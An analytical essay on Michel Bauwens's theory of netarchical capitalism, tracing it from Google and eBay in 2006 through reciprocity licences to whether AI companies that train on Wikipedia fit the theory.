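# Michel Bauwens's theory of netarchical capitalism and its application to AI companies

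## What does Bauwens mean by netarchical capitalism?

Netarchical capitalism is Michel Bauwens's name for profit-making by firms that both enable and exploit cooperation among their users. In an interview with Araya, *Michel Bauwens on Peer-To-Peer Economics and Its Role in Reshaping Our World*, Bauwens explained "net-archy" as the hierarchy of the network. The term dates from the mid-2000s, before the present AI industry existed, and originally referred to Google, Amazon, eBay and Skype. Bauwens, a Belgian who had founded two internet companies and directed e-business strategy at the telecoms firm Belgacom, left business to study how peer-to-peer networks might change the economy. According to Dafermos's *Role of Michel Bauwens and the P2P Foundation*, the foundation grew out of a mailing list that Bauwens started in 2005. It documents and promotes peer-to-peer cooperation, largely through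 a public wiki that consists in large part of excerpts from other writers.

### Commons, peer production and two kinds of value

Bauwens uses "commons" to mean a resource that a community shares and maintains under its own rules, such as Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. In an interview with Gerhardt (2020), he described peer production as the making of such resources by people who join in freely, without anyone's permission. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who coined the phrase "commons-based peer production", had defined it as production without market prices or managers' orders. Bauwens adds that peer production is only a "proto-mode of production" that still depends on capital as long as contributors cannot earn a living within the system they are building.

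Bauwens described how peer production works in *The Political Economy of Peer Production* (2005). People contribute to a project without being selected beforehand, and others check their work afterwards. Members who disagree with the project's leaders can copy the existing work and start their own version, which programmers call forking. A licence such as the General Public License keeps the code shared by requiring anyone who distributes an altered version to release the alterations on the same terms.

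The theory also relies on an old distinction in political economy between use value, which is how useful a thing is to its user, and exchange value, which is what it sells for in a market. A free encyclopedia article on kidney stones may be very useful to a patient but earn nothing. Peer production creates mostly use value, so its participants need wages from elsewhere, as Bauwens admitted. A firm that can attach something saleable to the free article, such as an advert or a service contract, obtains exchange value from other people's work. This is value capture when little or nothing goes back to those people. In the P2P Foundation's *Towards the Distribution of Everything* (2006), Bauwens complained that corporations were returning too little to peer producers to sustain the process over the long term. He was concerned more with how contributors would support themselves than with theft,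 since they had given their work freely.

### The argument of January 2006

Bauwens wrote about a "netarchical class" in 2005. He set out the longer argument on 10 January 2006 in a blog post, the P2P Foundation's *The hypothesis of Netarchical Capitalism*, which he took from an unpublished manuscript. He posted it in response to a debate about an essay that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had published two days earlier, Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006). Lanier coined "Antigora" to mean a privately owned digital meeting place that profits greatly from the unpaid or barely paid labour of the people around its edge.

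Bauwens began from two existing accounts of power in the information economy. The first, the thesis of cognitive capitalism, holds that capital once grew mainly by accumulating machinery but now does so by accumulating knowledge assets such as copyrights and patents, like those a drug company lives off. The second came from the media theorist McKenzie Wark, whose *A Hacker's Manifesto* (2013 edition) first went online in 1999. Wark used "vector" for any means by which information moves, from the telegraph to the archive, and "vectoralist class" for those who control the vectors. This class owns the means of making money from the work of "hackers", Wark's term for everyone who creates new information, including musicians and scientists.

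Bauwens thought both accounts described the decades after 1968 rather well but missed a newer development. People were building a large information commons outside the control of patent and copyright owners, on an internet that the vectoralists did not really own, and some companies were still doing very well there. Bauwens concluded that a new capitalist sub-class had appeared, which profited from cooperation without needing to accumulate knowledge assets or monopolize the channels. Its members placed themselves at crucial nodes of the network and offered themselves as "voluntary hubs".

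The word "voluntary" is important there. In the 2005 essay, Bauwens had contrasted American air travel, where planes have to pass through certain airports, with the road system, where drivers can go around the hubs. The internet was supposed to resemble the roads. Bauwens went on to predict that the vectoralists, despite their success in tightening copyright law, were already at the height of their power and would give way to the netarchists.

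### What the firms lived on

The essay's republished version, the P2P Foundation's *The concept and thesis of netarchical capitalism* (2006), lists Yahoo and five other firms as examples. Bauwens mentioned Yahoo only as a portal and intermediary. He did not explain how eBay and Skype made money. eBay charged sellers, and Skype charged for calls to ordinary telephones.

| Firm | What users or volunteers supplied | What the firm supplied | Where the money arose |
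|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Open-source code | Support and related services | Payment for those services |
| Amazon | Reviews and advice to other customers | A shop between publishers and readers | Sales of books and other goods |
| Google | Web pages and the links between them | Index, ranking and computers | Adverts |
| eBay | Goods, listings and bids | A marketplace | Charges to sellers |
| Skype | Processing power of their own computers | Calling software | Calls to ordinary telephones |

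These cases differ more than a single label suggests. Red Hat is the clearest example of a firm that earns money from something it does not own, but its business was servicing software, and Bauwens allowed that such firms might be a subset of the new type. Amazon would still have been a bookseller without its reviews, though in Bauwens's view an unremarkable one. eBay, which Bauwens credited with 64 million active users and 260,000 associated stores, would have had nothing to sell without its users. Skype's users contributed equipment more than cooperation, and they created no commons. Bauwens called this "user-capitalization," in which millions of people each contribute a small amount of equipment and the company avoids the expense of building the whole system.

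Each of the five firms relied on outsiders for an essential input that it did not have to own. The firms still owned other important assets. Bauwens acknowledged that Google had its algorithms and vast machinery, and that all these firms used patents as a "secondary strategy" when it suited them.

Google is the case to follow through. People write pages for their own reasons, and link to other pages they find useful. Google's software copies the pages into an index and treats the links as evidence of quality. Its founders gave the formula in 1998, when Google was still a university prototype. For a page A to which pages T1 to Tn link, Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, defined the score as

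PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a page that itself ranks highly, and for less when that page links to many others. Suppose a hobbyist's page has two incoming links, one from a page with a score of 4 and eight outgoing links, the other from a page with a score of 1 and two outgoing links. Each passes on 0.5, and the hobbyist's page scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 1 = 1. Without the first link it would score 0.575. The software also used the wording of links as a description of the pages they led to, and a crawl of 24 million pages yielded more than 259 million such descriptions. Nobody had written them for Google.

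Google made its money at the next step, when advertisers bid to appear beside the results and generally paid when someone clicked. Advertisers provided about 99% of its revenue in 2005, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Google also told investors that it sent a significant amount of traffic to websites with which it had no business relationship, so the hobbyist who had supplied the page and contributed slightly to the ranking gained the searcher as a reader.

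Some sites received money too. Through its AdSense programme, Google placed adverts on other people's pages and passed most of the income to them. Newswatch's *Google's profit surges 82% with advertising boom* (2006) put revenue for the last quarter of 2005 at $1.92 billion, or $1.29 billion after commissions to these partners, so about a third of the total went to the partners. Much of that went to large commercial sites, and a volunteer project without adverts got none of it. Still, "exploit" in this theory cannot mean that the people who made the web got nothing back. Google also had a business reason to want the web to flourish, because it expected better content to bring more searches.

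### Useful, dangerous and dependent on trust

That shared interest helps explain why Bauwens was fairly generous to the netarchists in 2006; the word "parasitical" came later, in the interview with Araya. Bauwens held that new classes in history usually begin by advancing new ways of producing. The netarchists did not make their money by selling scarce copies, so they had no particular reason to support digital locks on computers or the jailing of young people who shared music. They funded and developed tools that peer producers used. They also let small traders, whom Bauwens called "minipreneurs", sell self-published books or their own designs and depend less on a salary.

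Yet their need for profit made them "dangerous trustees of commons-favorable protocols". Protocols here are the rules and technical standards under which people share. A trustee is supposed to act for the beneficiaries, but they had to satisfy advertisers and investors. Bauwens expected them to drift towards monopoly, or at least towards short-term tactics that hurt their users, and wanted traders to have open platforms as an alternative.

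Until such platforms existed, users could restrain netarchical firms by leaving. Bauwens wrote that these firms "try to rig the game" but can get away with only so much, because users who lose trust will go, as they had repeatedly done in the search market before Google dominated it. This was a reasonable belief in January 2006, when most searches still went to other companies. Google's share in November 2005 was 46.3%, according to figures in Newswatch. Google warned investors that dissatisfied users might move to competitors, and in its annual report for 2007 it called users' trust "paramount" and promised not to bias results for money.

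In an appendix to the 1998 paper, Google's founders, Brin and Page, described a case where the restraint worked. OpenText, a search engine, had reportedly sold places at the top of its results. An uproar followed, and OpenText ceased to be a viable search engine. But Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate subtler bias, such as a small bonus for the pages of friendly companies, because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate.

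Users also need an alternative to switch to. Lanier judged that Google had not yet locked anyone in, but guessed that it would within a year or two, once others had built new structures on top of it. Leaving eBay was already harder than changing search engines, which a person can do alone and in a moment, because a seller who quits an auction site loses access to its buyers. Bauwens took his evidence that the need for users' trust restrains platform owners from search, where it was strongest, and applied it to all netarchical capitalists.

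### Do these firms own the channels after all?

A reader named Joe raised an objection central to the theory in a comment on the republished essay. He pointed out that Bauwens had defined vectoralists as the class that controls the means through which information must pass to earn money, but had then denied that the new infrastructure belonged to them, even though several of the companies he gave as examples own such means. Joe also asked what distinguished the new platforms from the old shipping, telegraph and telephone monopolies.

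Bauwens answered that Wark's vectoralists use copyright and monopoly media to control both production and transmission, whereas the platforms could monopolise neither and profited by encouraging peers to produce and share. Joe replied that this was a new definition, and that the one in the essay fitted a seventeenth-century delivery service as well as it fitted Amazon. Bauwens then restated his case with an example from music. Musicians once needed an expensive studio and a record contract, but they can now record and distribute music without either, and the platforms "invite" people to share without having exclusive control. He conceded that, although people can use their own channels, the platforms' role as intermediary is crucial "because of network effects". Services with network effects tend to become more useful to each person as more people join. He also granted that users had not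 gained control over monetisation.

Bauwens has the stronger argument about the difference in method. Wark ties vectoral power closely to intellectual property and describes freely given information as a threat to the vectoralists' existence. That fits a record company, which loses sales when people give music away, but Google gains when people put up free pages. Anyone who puts both in one class has to explain why record companies sue people for sharing while Google indexes what people share.

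Joe is right about ownership. In Wark's manifesto, the vectoral class seeks control of the stock of information, its flow and the vector itself, so its power never rested on copyright alone. Wark (2019), in *Capital Is Dead*, counts Google's co-founder Sergey Brin among the vectoralists and thinks it "far better to own the vector" than to own stocks or flows. Bauwens's own words from 2005 are even more awkward. His essay says of Amazon, eBay and Google, "Their power relies on their ownership of the platform."

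In *Vectors Mutate*, Guillier (2024) agrees with Bauwens that intellectual property is no longer these companies' main source of income, though they still fight over patents and guard their software. But Guillier keeps them in the vectoralist class, as "gateowners" who let everybody in and profit from owning the space. The same class includes the older gatekeepers, who chose what to publish. This classification is simpler than adding a separate netarchical class, and it keeps Bauwens's observation about how these companies make money.

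Bauwens never properly answered the question about telephone monopolies. Telephone companies also earned their income from conversations they hosted but did not own. He could have replied that calls leave nothing behind for the next caller, whereas links and reviews accumulate, and firms use them to serve people who had no part in creating them. That reply would have distinguished Google and Amazon from telephone companies fairly well, but it would hardly have distinguished Skype.

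Bauwens concedes that network effects exist, but they weaken his argument more than he allowed. A musician can publish on a private website, but if the listeners are all on one platform, using it is voluntary mainly in name. Users who no longer trust the platform's owner may stay because the other users are there, and the larger the platform grows, the less the owner has to fear from their leaving.

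## How did the theory develop, and what remedy did it propose?

By 2012 Bauwens accepted that leaving a platform can have drawbacks. In *The $100 bn Facebook question*, published by openDemocracy, he wrote that people who stay off Facebook risk relative isolation from the friends who use it. In later work with the political economist Vasilis Kostakis, he relied less on users' freedom to leave. The two asked who controls the infrastructure people use to cooperate, and for what purpose.

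### Four scenarios

In *Network Society and Future Scenarios for a Collaborative Economy* (2014), Kostakis and Bauwens placed networked projects on two axes. The vertical axis runs from centralised control of the technology and a global orientation to distributed control and a local orientation. The horizontal axis runs from for-profit projects, which subordinate any social good to shareholders' profit, to "for-benefit" projects, which subordinate any profit to the social goal. In *Peer to Peer* (2019), Bauwens, Kostakis and Pazaitis kept the scheme but renamed the local scenario from "resilient communities" to "localized commons".

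| | For profit | For benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised control, global orientation** | Netarchical capitalism: Facebook | Global commons: Wikipedia |
| **Distributed control, local orientation** | Distributed capitalism: Bitcoin | Local commons: Transition Towns |

Facebook's users deal directly with one another on the front end, the part of the system they can see. The company alone controls the back end, which holds their data and limits what they can do, and it sells their attention to advertisers. Bitcoin has no such owner, and anyone can inspect its code. Kostakis and Bauwens still classed it as capitalist because the code caps the number of coins, so early buyers gain as demand rises, and because a small group had already accumulated many of them.

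Bauwens and his co-authors preferred global commons, such as Wikipedia, to local projects because local groups cannot solve every problem on their own. Transition Towns, for example, is a movement that grew out of a 2006 project in the English town of Totnes and prepares local communities for scarcer oil and a changing climate. A coastal community may manage its fishery well and still lose the fish to industrial fleets outside national waters.

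The vertical axis combines global reach with central control, which do not always go together. Bitcoin is as global as Facebook but has no central control, and Wikipedia is in the top row, but not because an owner controls it. Kostakis and Bauwens partly admitted this when they wrote that, on the for-benefit side, they were looking at a community's orientation rather than its technology. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter counted as distributed capitalism in 2014 and as netarchical in 2019.

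### The crisis of value

Kostakis and Bauwens argued that netarchical capitalism would eventually damage capitalism itself. People create ever more useful things outside the market, while the income goes to platform owners. They held that use value grows exponentially but the money made from it grows only linearly. By Bauwens's figures, Facebook in 2012 had nearly a billion users and earned $3.2 billion a year from advertising, or $3.79 per user, none of which went to the users. If more production takes this form, fewer people earn an income from what they produce, and firms run short of customers who can afford their goods, a problem Bauwens called the crisis of value.

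The description is more convincing than the prediction. Free articles and friendly messages have no price, so "exponential" is an impression rather than a measurement. The prediction also requires unpaid work to replace paid work on a large scale, but people who post photographs in their spare time can still have paid jobs. Bauwens cited an estimate that open-source software costs proprietary software firms $60 billion a year in revenue, but their former customers keep that money and can spend it elsewhere. Some peer production is also paid. In an exchange published in Keimform's *Capital(ism) for the Commons?*, Bauwens said that commercial companies paid 75% of Linux developers.

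The argument works better for particular occupations. Kostakis and Bauwens gave the example of a crowdsourcing firm that invites designers to compete to design a logo, picks one of 50 entries and often discards the other 49. Those 49 designers have worked for nothing in the trade they earn their living from, and their work has not added to a commons either.

### Are the users exploited?

The 2014 book calls the platforms' treatment of their users "hyper-exploitation" because the users receive none of the exchange value. Two years earlier, Bauwens had himself made the obvious objection to this view, that users receive a free service. He was responding to Christopher Land and Steffen Böhm of the University of Essex, who had argued that people who update their status or "friend" someone are labourers producing Facebook's basic commodity. Bauwens replied that users earn no wage and make no commodity,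 but create use value for one another, and that Facebook sells the attention that gathers around it. He doubted that users would find $3.79 a year very exploitative when they paid nothing and had joined voluntarily.

Marxist media scholars have argued over the same point without settling it. César Bolaño holds that using Facebook is a form of consumption and creates no value. Christian Fuchs answered in *Digital Labour* that users of a site funded by advertising are workers because they help produce what it sells. Fuchs (2015) also called the definition of productive labour "a theoretical, normative, and political question", so Facebook's financial accounts could not settle it.

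Users of a free service can still be exploited. Employees also benefit from having a job, but Marxists still call wage labour exploitation because of how employer and worker divide the product. However, Facebook could have shared only a small sum with each user in 2012, less than $3.79 after costs. The charge of exploitation is more serious where people cannot leave without losing touch with others, or where their unpaid contributions undercut their own paid work. Value capture is a weaker claim than exploitation, and Bauwens could hold it in 2012 while denying that the users were exploited workers.

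### Extractive and generative firms

The 2019 book distinguishes extractive firms from generative ones, regardless of whether their users are workers. An extractive firm maximises its profit and reinvests too little in the communities it depends on, while a generative firm adds to those communities and gives contributors a livelihood. Bauwens and colleagues compare the two with industrial farming, which impoverishes the soil, and permaculture, which improves it. Airbnb is extractive in their view because it takes a cut of each exchange without directly helping to build places to stay.

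Their generative examples include Enspiral, a network of about 300 professionals that began in New Zealand in 2008. Its member companies sell services and software, such as the open-source decision-making tool Loomio, and usually pass 20% of their revenue to a shared foundation. Almost half of that covers the foundation's running costs, and members decide together which new projects get the rest. Outside investors' returns are capped. The company they invest in issues shares that it must later buy back at an agreed price. It can then put all its profit into its social purpose.

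Bauwens and colleagues regarded "extractive" and "generative" as the ends of a scale and expected every firm to fall somewhere between them. IBM is hard to place on it. The 2014 book repeats an estimate that IBM was spending about $100 million a year on Linux. If the whole community's work was worth $1 billion and IBM could use half of it, the company was getting $500 million of software for a fifth of the price. But IBM's programmers also improved Linux for everyone else. Neither book specifies how much a firm must give back to count as generative.

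### The licence paradox and the remedy

In *From the Communism of Capital to Capital for the Commons*, Bauwens and Kostakis (2014) traced IBM's advantage to the General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anybody use a program or contribute to it, which they compared to the communist principle "from each according to his abilities, to each according to ...". Since "anybody" includes multinationals, the most generous licences are also the most useful to large firms, which get the code for free. Contributors who earn money from the work often do so as employees of those firms.

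Cooperatives have the opposite weakness. They divide their income among their members but often guard their knowledge with patents and copyrights, as other companies do, and can be reluctant to admit newcomers. Bauwens and Kostakis wanted to join the two movements in "open cooperatives", whose statutes would require them to produce commons. The knowledge would stay free to share, and the cooperatives would sell what is scarce, such as machines or services, and use the proceeds to pay the people who create the knowledge.

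A reciprocity licence was meant to keep other firms from taking that income. It was modelled on the Peer Production License, which Dmytri Kleiner proposed in 2010. As Bauwens and Kostakis described it, companies that contribute to the commons may use the work commercially for free, while those that contribute nothing pay a fee. The non-commercial licences of Creative Commons, an organisation that publishes standard licences, bar commercial use even by contributors. Bauwens and Kostakis thought this stops an economy from growing around shared work.

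### One play under two kinds of licence

Their article gives a small real example, *The Man with the Spotted Tie*, which is probably the first play written collaboratively on a wiki. Kostakis's research group in Greece, the P2P Lab, published it in 2012.

Suppose first that the group had chosen an ordinary open, share-alike licence, similar to the GPL. A school could have performed the play for free. A commercial theatre could have too, and kept all the ticket money, as long as it credited the writers and shared any adapted script on the same terms. The writers would have gained an audience and perhaps a better script, but no money towards the next play.

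The group used a modified Creative Commons licence that allowed non-profit performances for free, but anyone who wanted to make a profit had to negotiate with the writers. These deals brought in a little capital, which the group put towards a translation and an international platform for writing plays. Under the reciprocity licence Bauwens and Kostakis imagined, a theatre could also have earned permission by contributing something, such as a translation. If the writers had belonged to a theatre cooperative, ticket sales could have paid them directly. The case shows that income from performances, where seats are limited, can fund free scripts, though the amounts were far too small for anyone to live on.

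Kleiner's own licence is stricter than this. Meretz (2014), in *Socialist Licenses?*, quoted its central rule, which allows commercial use only by worker-owned businesses that distribute all their gains among the worker-owners. A troupe owned by its actors could stage the play and sell tickets. A theatre with outside shareholders would need a separate agreement, however many translations it had contributed. Kleiner made permission depend on who owns the firm, whereas Bauwens and Kostakis cared about what the firm gives back. They did not consider his licence perfect and said later ones could differ in detail.

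### Does the remedy make the commons less open?

Stefan Meretz, a German software engineer and theorist of the commons, objected that such a licence brings market logic into the commons. Under the GPL, people contribute because they want to, and nobody has to pay or qualify. A reciprocity licence excludes some people until they offer something in exchange. *Between copyleft and copyfarleft*, which takes its title from Kleiner's word for licences of this type, cites other critics, including Toner, who pointed out that successful commons projects had not excluded anyone in this way. The article also lists Bauwens among those who saw a risk in excluding companies.

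Bauwens replied to Meretz that the licence encourages commerce and requires only "some form of negotiated reciprocity", which need not be an equal exchange. He gave the example of an indigenous community that publishes its traditional knowledge. Under the GPL, any company could profit from that knowledge and owe the community nothing, while a reciprocity licence would give the community a claim to a share of the profits. Meretz answered that people negotiate in ordinary markets too, and that in the long run the terms would settle at the usual price.

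The critics are right about openness, and Bauwens granted that the licence restricts a use that the GPL allows. It also requires someone to judge whether a company has contributed enough, which the GPL does not. The question is whether the income justifies these drawbacks. Bauwens (2014) wrote in a blog comment that only the minority of users who gave nothing back would pay, and that maximising fees was not the point. That answers part of the worry about exclusion, but it weakens the case for the licence as a source of income. If few companies pay, most contributors will have to live on what the cooperatives sell.

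In *The Coming Revolution of Peer Production and Revolutionary Cooperatives*, the anthropologist Jakob Rigi (2014) doubted that cooperatives could escape capitalism by selling on the market. He used Marx's theory that a product's value depends on the average labour time needed to make it. If ten bakeries, one of them a cooperative, take 10 minutes per loaf on average, each is paid for 10 minutes of labour per loaf. A cooperative that needs 12 minutes loses two to its competitors, while one that needs only 8 gains two minutes of their labour. In Rigi's terms, the slower cooperative is exploited and the faster one is an exploiter. Readers who reject Marx's theory can still accept that a slow cooperative earns less per hour of work and may go bankrupt.

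Rigi therefore preferred the GPL, whose share-alike rule has companies contribute code back to the commons. IBM's work on Linux suggests that this is a strong argument for software, but improved code does not give volunteers an income. Bauwens and Kostakis conceded that competition pushes cooperatives to behave like other firms, so they wanted the statutes to include a duty to the commons. Such a clause can protect a cooperative's purpose, but it cannot lower the price of what the cooperative sells.

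In 2014 Bauwens and Kostakis named only one group using Kleiner's licence, the translators' collective Guerrilla Translation, which was using it only as an experiment. Their 2019 manifesto came out under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the distribution of altered versions.

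## Do AI companies fit the theory?

Bauwens does not appear to have published a developed account of AI companies as netarchical capitalists. His essays and interviews since 2023 contain scattered remarks about these companies, some harsh, but he has not connected those remarks to his 2006 theory. Calling OpenAI or Anthropic netarchical is therefore an inference from the theory, and his remarks only partly support that inference.

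### What Bauwens has said about AI companies

Bauwens came closest in a French interview of 5 January 2024, *Bifurquer d'un système de valeurs marchandes vers un système de valeurs contributives* (Bauwens and Chaix, 2024), which discussed how commons might survive alongside markets and states. He said that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon make their exceptional profits by building "false commons", places where people exchange things and the owner taxes the exchange. He also said that "netarchical", algorithmic capitalism turns people's emotions and the rest of their mental life into merchandise.

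Victor Chaix then asked about ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, for which OpenAI had used works published under open licences. Bauwens answered that one, two or three private companies end up dominating every commons that has some success, and gave open geographic data as his example. He granted that the companies' money helps finance the commons and pleases the developers. But he said the arrangement also helps existing capitalism reproduce itself, which in his view leads to what Chaix had described. Bauwens did not call OpenAI netarchical in this answer, but he applied the licence paradox of 2014 to AI and recommended the same remedy, a reciprocity licence.

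A year later, in *AI and the Advent of the Age of the Brahmin Workers*, Bauwens (2025) wrote that people had had reason to fear that "closed source oligarchic and technocratic companies", such as OpenAI, would monopolize AI. He thought open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had made this avoidable. As a warning, he recalled that businesses had regained much of their control over the internet after 2000 by routing people through central servers. That comparison links AI to the history of platforms, but it concerns control of the infrastructure. He did not mention the volunteers whose writing went into the models.

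Bauwens made his strongest statement about AI in *Three Speculative Futurists* (2026), where he wrote that it has brought "a new mode of Extraction, with a new class of techno-oligarchs". He did not explain how the extraction works or how this class differs from the netarchists. He had also called the netarchists a new class in 2005, so the phrase could describe their successors. But he could have used the term "netarchists" again if he thought AI companies were more of the same.

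Elsewhere, Bauwens focuses more on what AI might do than on who sells it. In *The historical evolution of translocal civilizational infrastructures*, he calls AI a "universal synthetic machine" that could combine scattered knowledge and help people perceive changes in soils, watersheds and the climate. The podcasts add little. Orchestrate all the Things' *AI Without the Magic* (2026) is described as a conversation about hype and about using AI without giving up critical thinking. The summary of World of Wisdom's *225. Michel Bauwens* (June 2024) lists capitalism's exploitation of human cooperation and the "human-centric" use of AI as separate topics.

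Other people have made the connection more directly, some of them on Bauwens's own sites. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of other writers' texts, reproduces a May 2023 essay by the Canadian author Naomi Klein. Klein called AI models "enclosure and appropriation machines" and expected their makers to do what earlier platforms had done, giving a product away until competitors fail and then bringing in adverts, surveillance and rising fees. The wiki also carries part of a 2023 paper by Huang and Siddarth, which lists ways AI could damage the digital commons. These texts may or may not match Bauwens's own opinions.

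Bauwens's co-author Kostakis has gone further than Bauwens in two articles. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, ask whether AI will repeat the history of Linux by "building commons that corporations enclose". Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, write that a few AI companies have turned Wikipedia into a "private extraction layer". Neither phrase matches Bauwens's definition of netarchical capitalism, which requires a firm to enable cooperation as well as exploit it.

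### One article, from volunteer to paid answer

We can test the definition on the earlier example of the free encyclopedia article on kidney stones. Volunteers write it, and other volunteers check and correct it. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, pays for the servers. The licence lets anyone, including companies, reuse the text. Software run by an AI company or its supplier downloads a copy and adds it to a vast collection of texts.

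The company then trains a model on the collection. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of T tokens, the usual measure of the model's error is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(x1) + ln p(x2 | x1) + … + ln p(xT | x1, …, xT−1)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Training changes the model's parameters, also called weights, in many small steps that reduce L. Suppose the article states that most kidney stones contain calcium, and the model at first gives "calcium" a probability of 0.2 at that point. The word then adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum before the division by T. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The weights now hold a trace of the sentence, mixed with traces of everything else in the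 collection, and nothing in them points back to the volunteers.

Later a patient with a subscription asks the company's chatbot about kidney stones. The company's computers run the question through the weights and produce an answer in new wording, and the company keeps the fee. If the patient marks the answer as unhelpful or corrects it, the company may also use that feedback to train the next version.

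| | Google's search engine in 2006 | A company selling answers from a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| **What it copies** | The article and the links to it | The article |
| **What it keeps to itself** | Ranking software and index | The model's weights |
| **What it sells** | Adverts beside the results | Subscriptions, or answers by quantity |
| **What Wikipedia gets back** | Readers | Fewer readers, or a link if the chatbot gives its sources |
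| **How a website can refuse** | Block the crawler and lose the readers | Block future crawls, though existing weights stay as they are |

### Where the theory fits and where it fails

AI companies match the first half of the theory well. They depend on work they neither commissioned nor paid for, and they earn money from products built on it. Wikimedia's sites have been one of the largest sources of training data for language models, according to the Portulans Institute's *What Wikipedia Can Teach Us About Innovation*, which cites the *Washington Post* and the Wikimedia Foundation.

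Bauwens's interview with Chaix contains an idea that fits AI companies better than anything he wrote about Facebook. He contrasted Karl Marx, who traced profit to the exploitation of hired workers, with the nineteenth-century French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who traced it to cooperation, because people produce more together than separately. Bauwens thought present-day capitalism was moving closer to Proudhon's account. Training data is a good example, although Bauwens did not use it. One article on kidney stones adds almost nothing to a model, but combining it with millions of others creates a great deal of value, which the company keeps.

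AI companies fit the theory much less well on ownership. Bauwens described netarchists as profiting without accumulating knowledge assets, but a closed model is a knowledge asset that is expensive to make, kept secret by its owner, and available only to customers who pay for access. Companies that sell such access are closer to cognitive capitalism, and to Wark's vectoralists, than to the firms Bauwens had in mind in 2006. This applies mainly to closed models, because a company that publishes its weights gives up much of this control.

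Open inputs do not prevent AI companies from turning shared resources into private income. In *The AI Commons Licence*, a guest article that Bauwens published on his Substack, Lenartowicz argues that platform terms, cloud contracts and similar agreements now determine who captures the value of AI. "This is how enclosure happens now," Lenartowicz writes, meaning that such terms can privatize the income from shared resources without taking the resources away. For example, Wikipedia stays open while an AI company charges for products it has made from Wikipedia's content.

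AI companies also do little to host cooperation. eBay's sellers needed eBay to reach their buyers, whereas Wikipedia's editors would go on cooperating on Wikipedia if OpenAI closed. Chatbot users supply questions and corrections, as Google's and Facebook's users did, but each deals with the chatbot alone and adds nothing to a shared pool. This does not quite rule out the label, since Bauwens applied it to Skype, whose users created no commons either. Some volunteers also use AI models to write free software, and to that extent the companies do enable peer production, as any seller of tools does.

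The largest difference is in how much the companies depend on contributors' trust. The users who could restrain a netarchical firm by leaving also supplied its content. An AI company's customers and contributors are mostly different people. A subscriber who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another within minutes, but will usually do so over price or quality rather than the treatment of encyclopedia editors. The editors never joined the AI companies' services as contributors, so they can't restrain the companies by leaving. They can stop writing, but that would hurt Wikipedia's readers first and the companies much later, if at all.

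AI companies have some interest in a healthy Wikipedia because their models need fresh and reliable text. But each company gains if the others pay for the upkeep, and none can be sure its own restraint would make a difference.

This suggests applying Bauwens's label to a line of business rather than to a whole company. Google's search engine was a fair example of netarchical capitalism in 2006, but its closed AI models are a poor one. The economist Nick Srnicek argues in a recent book that AI is consolidating the power that big technology companies already had. He may be right, but a company can keep its power while changing how it earns money.

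### Is AI use weakening the commons?

In *How Generative AI May Undermine and Enclose the Digital Commons*, an extract on the P2P Foundation wiki, Huang and Siddarth suggest how this damage might happen. People may ask a model instead of visiting the website its data came from, and fewer visitors would mean fewer contributors, an effect that earlier researchers had named the "paradox of reuse". People might also keep new work out of the commons because they fear for their jobs or expect no credit. Huang and Siddarth made these predictions in 2023, when chatbots had only just become popular.

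Khattar and Kostakis, drawing partly on work by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, report that the bandwidth Wikimedia's sites use for multimedia downloads has risen by 50% since January 2024, and that automated programs that copy websites account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. These programs raise Wikimedia's costs fairly directly, because every request uses a server that donors pay for.

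The figures show less about the commons as a whole. They concern pictures, sound and video more than encyclopedia articles, and the 65% is a share of only the most expensive traffic. Some of the copying programs may not belong to AI companies. The figures also do not measure how many people read or edit Wikipedia. Khattar and Kostakis write that AI companies "took traffic away from Wikipedia", but give no count of human visits to support this.

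Even a clear fall in visits to Wikipedia would not prove that chatbots caused it, since people change how they look things up for other reasons. A convincing test would compare subjects that chatbots handle well with subjects they handle badly, before and after people began using chatbots. It would also have to count new editors, because Wikipedia can lose many casual readers without losing the few who would have become editors.

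Some AI companies now pay Wikipedia for access to its content. In November 2025 its co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping the site and pay for its Enterprise service, which delivers the content in bulk. The Wikimedia Foundation has since announced paid access for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. Khattar and Kostakis seem ambivalent about these deals. They find them "uncomfortably close to enclosure", yet call charging AI companies "a minimal condition for reciprocity". They consider a deal enclosure when its terms are secret, a few companies dominate and the community has no say.

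Their second thought is better. Readers can still open the article on kidney stones for free, and anyone may still copy it, so the deals have not restricted access. The payments also contradict their statement that no value flows back from models to the commons, though the money goes to the Foundation rather than the people who wrote the articles. Their worry about dependence is more serious. A foundation that relies on a few large customers may begin to plan around their needs, and those customers can threaten to stop paying while keeping the copies they have. Khattar and Kostakis therefore want to limit how much of Wikimedia's budget comes from any one company or industry.

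### Copying, closing and computing power

A good objection to calling AI training theft from the commons is that copying, unlike fishing, doesn't deplete the resource. The article on kidney stones is still there after a thousand companies have copied it. The objection is weaker against Bauwens, because his idea of a commons includes the community that maintains the resource, and volunteers' time does run out. He told Chaix that people give to a commons as a whole without expecting a direct return, but that they may stop if only a few benefit. He said they will ask why they should give when they are poor and others are getting rich.

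That is plausible, but not certain. Wikipedia's volunteers kept writing for years while Google sold adverts beside search results that included their articles. But Google sent them readers in return, and a chatbot that answers the question itself often does not. Researchers could ask editors whether they mind the profit or the missing readers more.

A different objection concerns the remedy. Molly White, a writer and Wikipedia editor, has argued that closing a commons may do more harm than the AI companies do. The reciprocity licence that Bauwens recommended to Chaix would also restrict small firms, and perhaps the community-run AI projects that Bauwens hopes for, if they sell anything to cover their costs. The largest AI companies could afford to pay and already hold copies of volunteers' earlier work, so a badly designed licence would protect them from newcomers.

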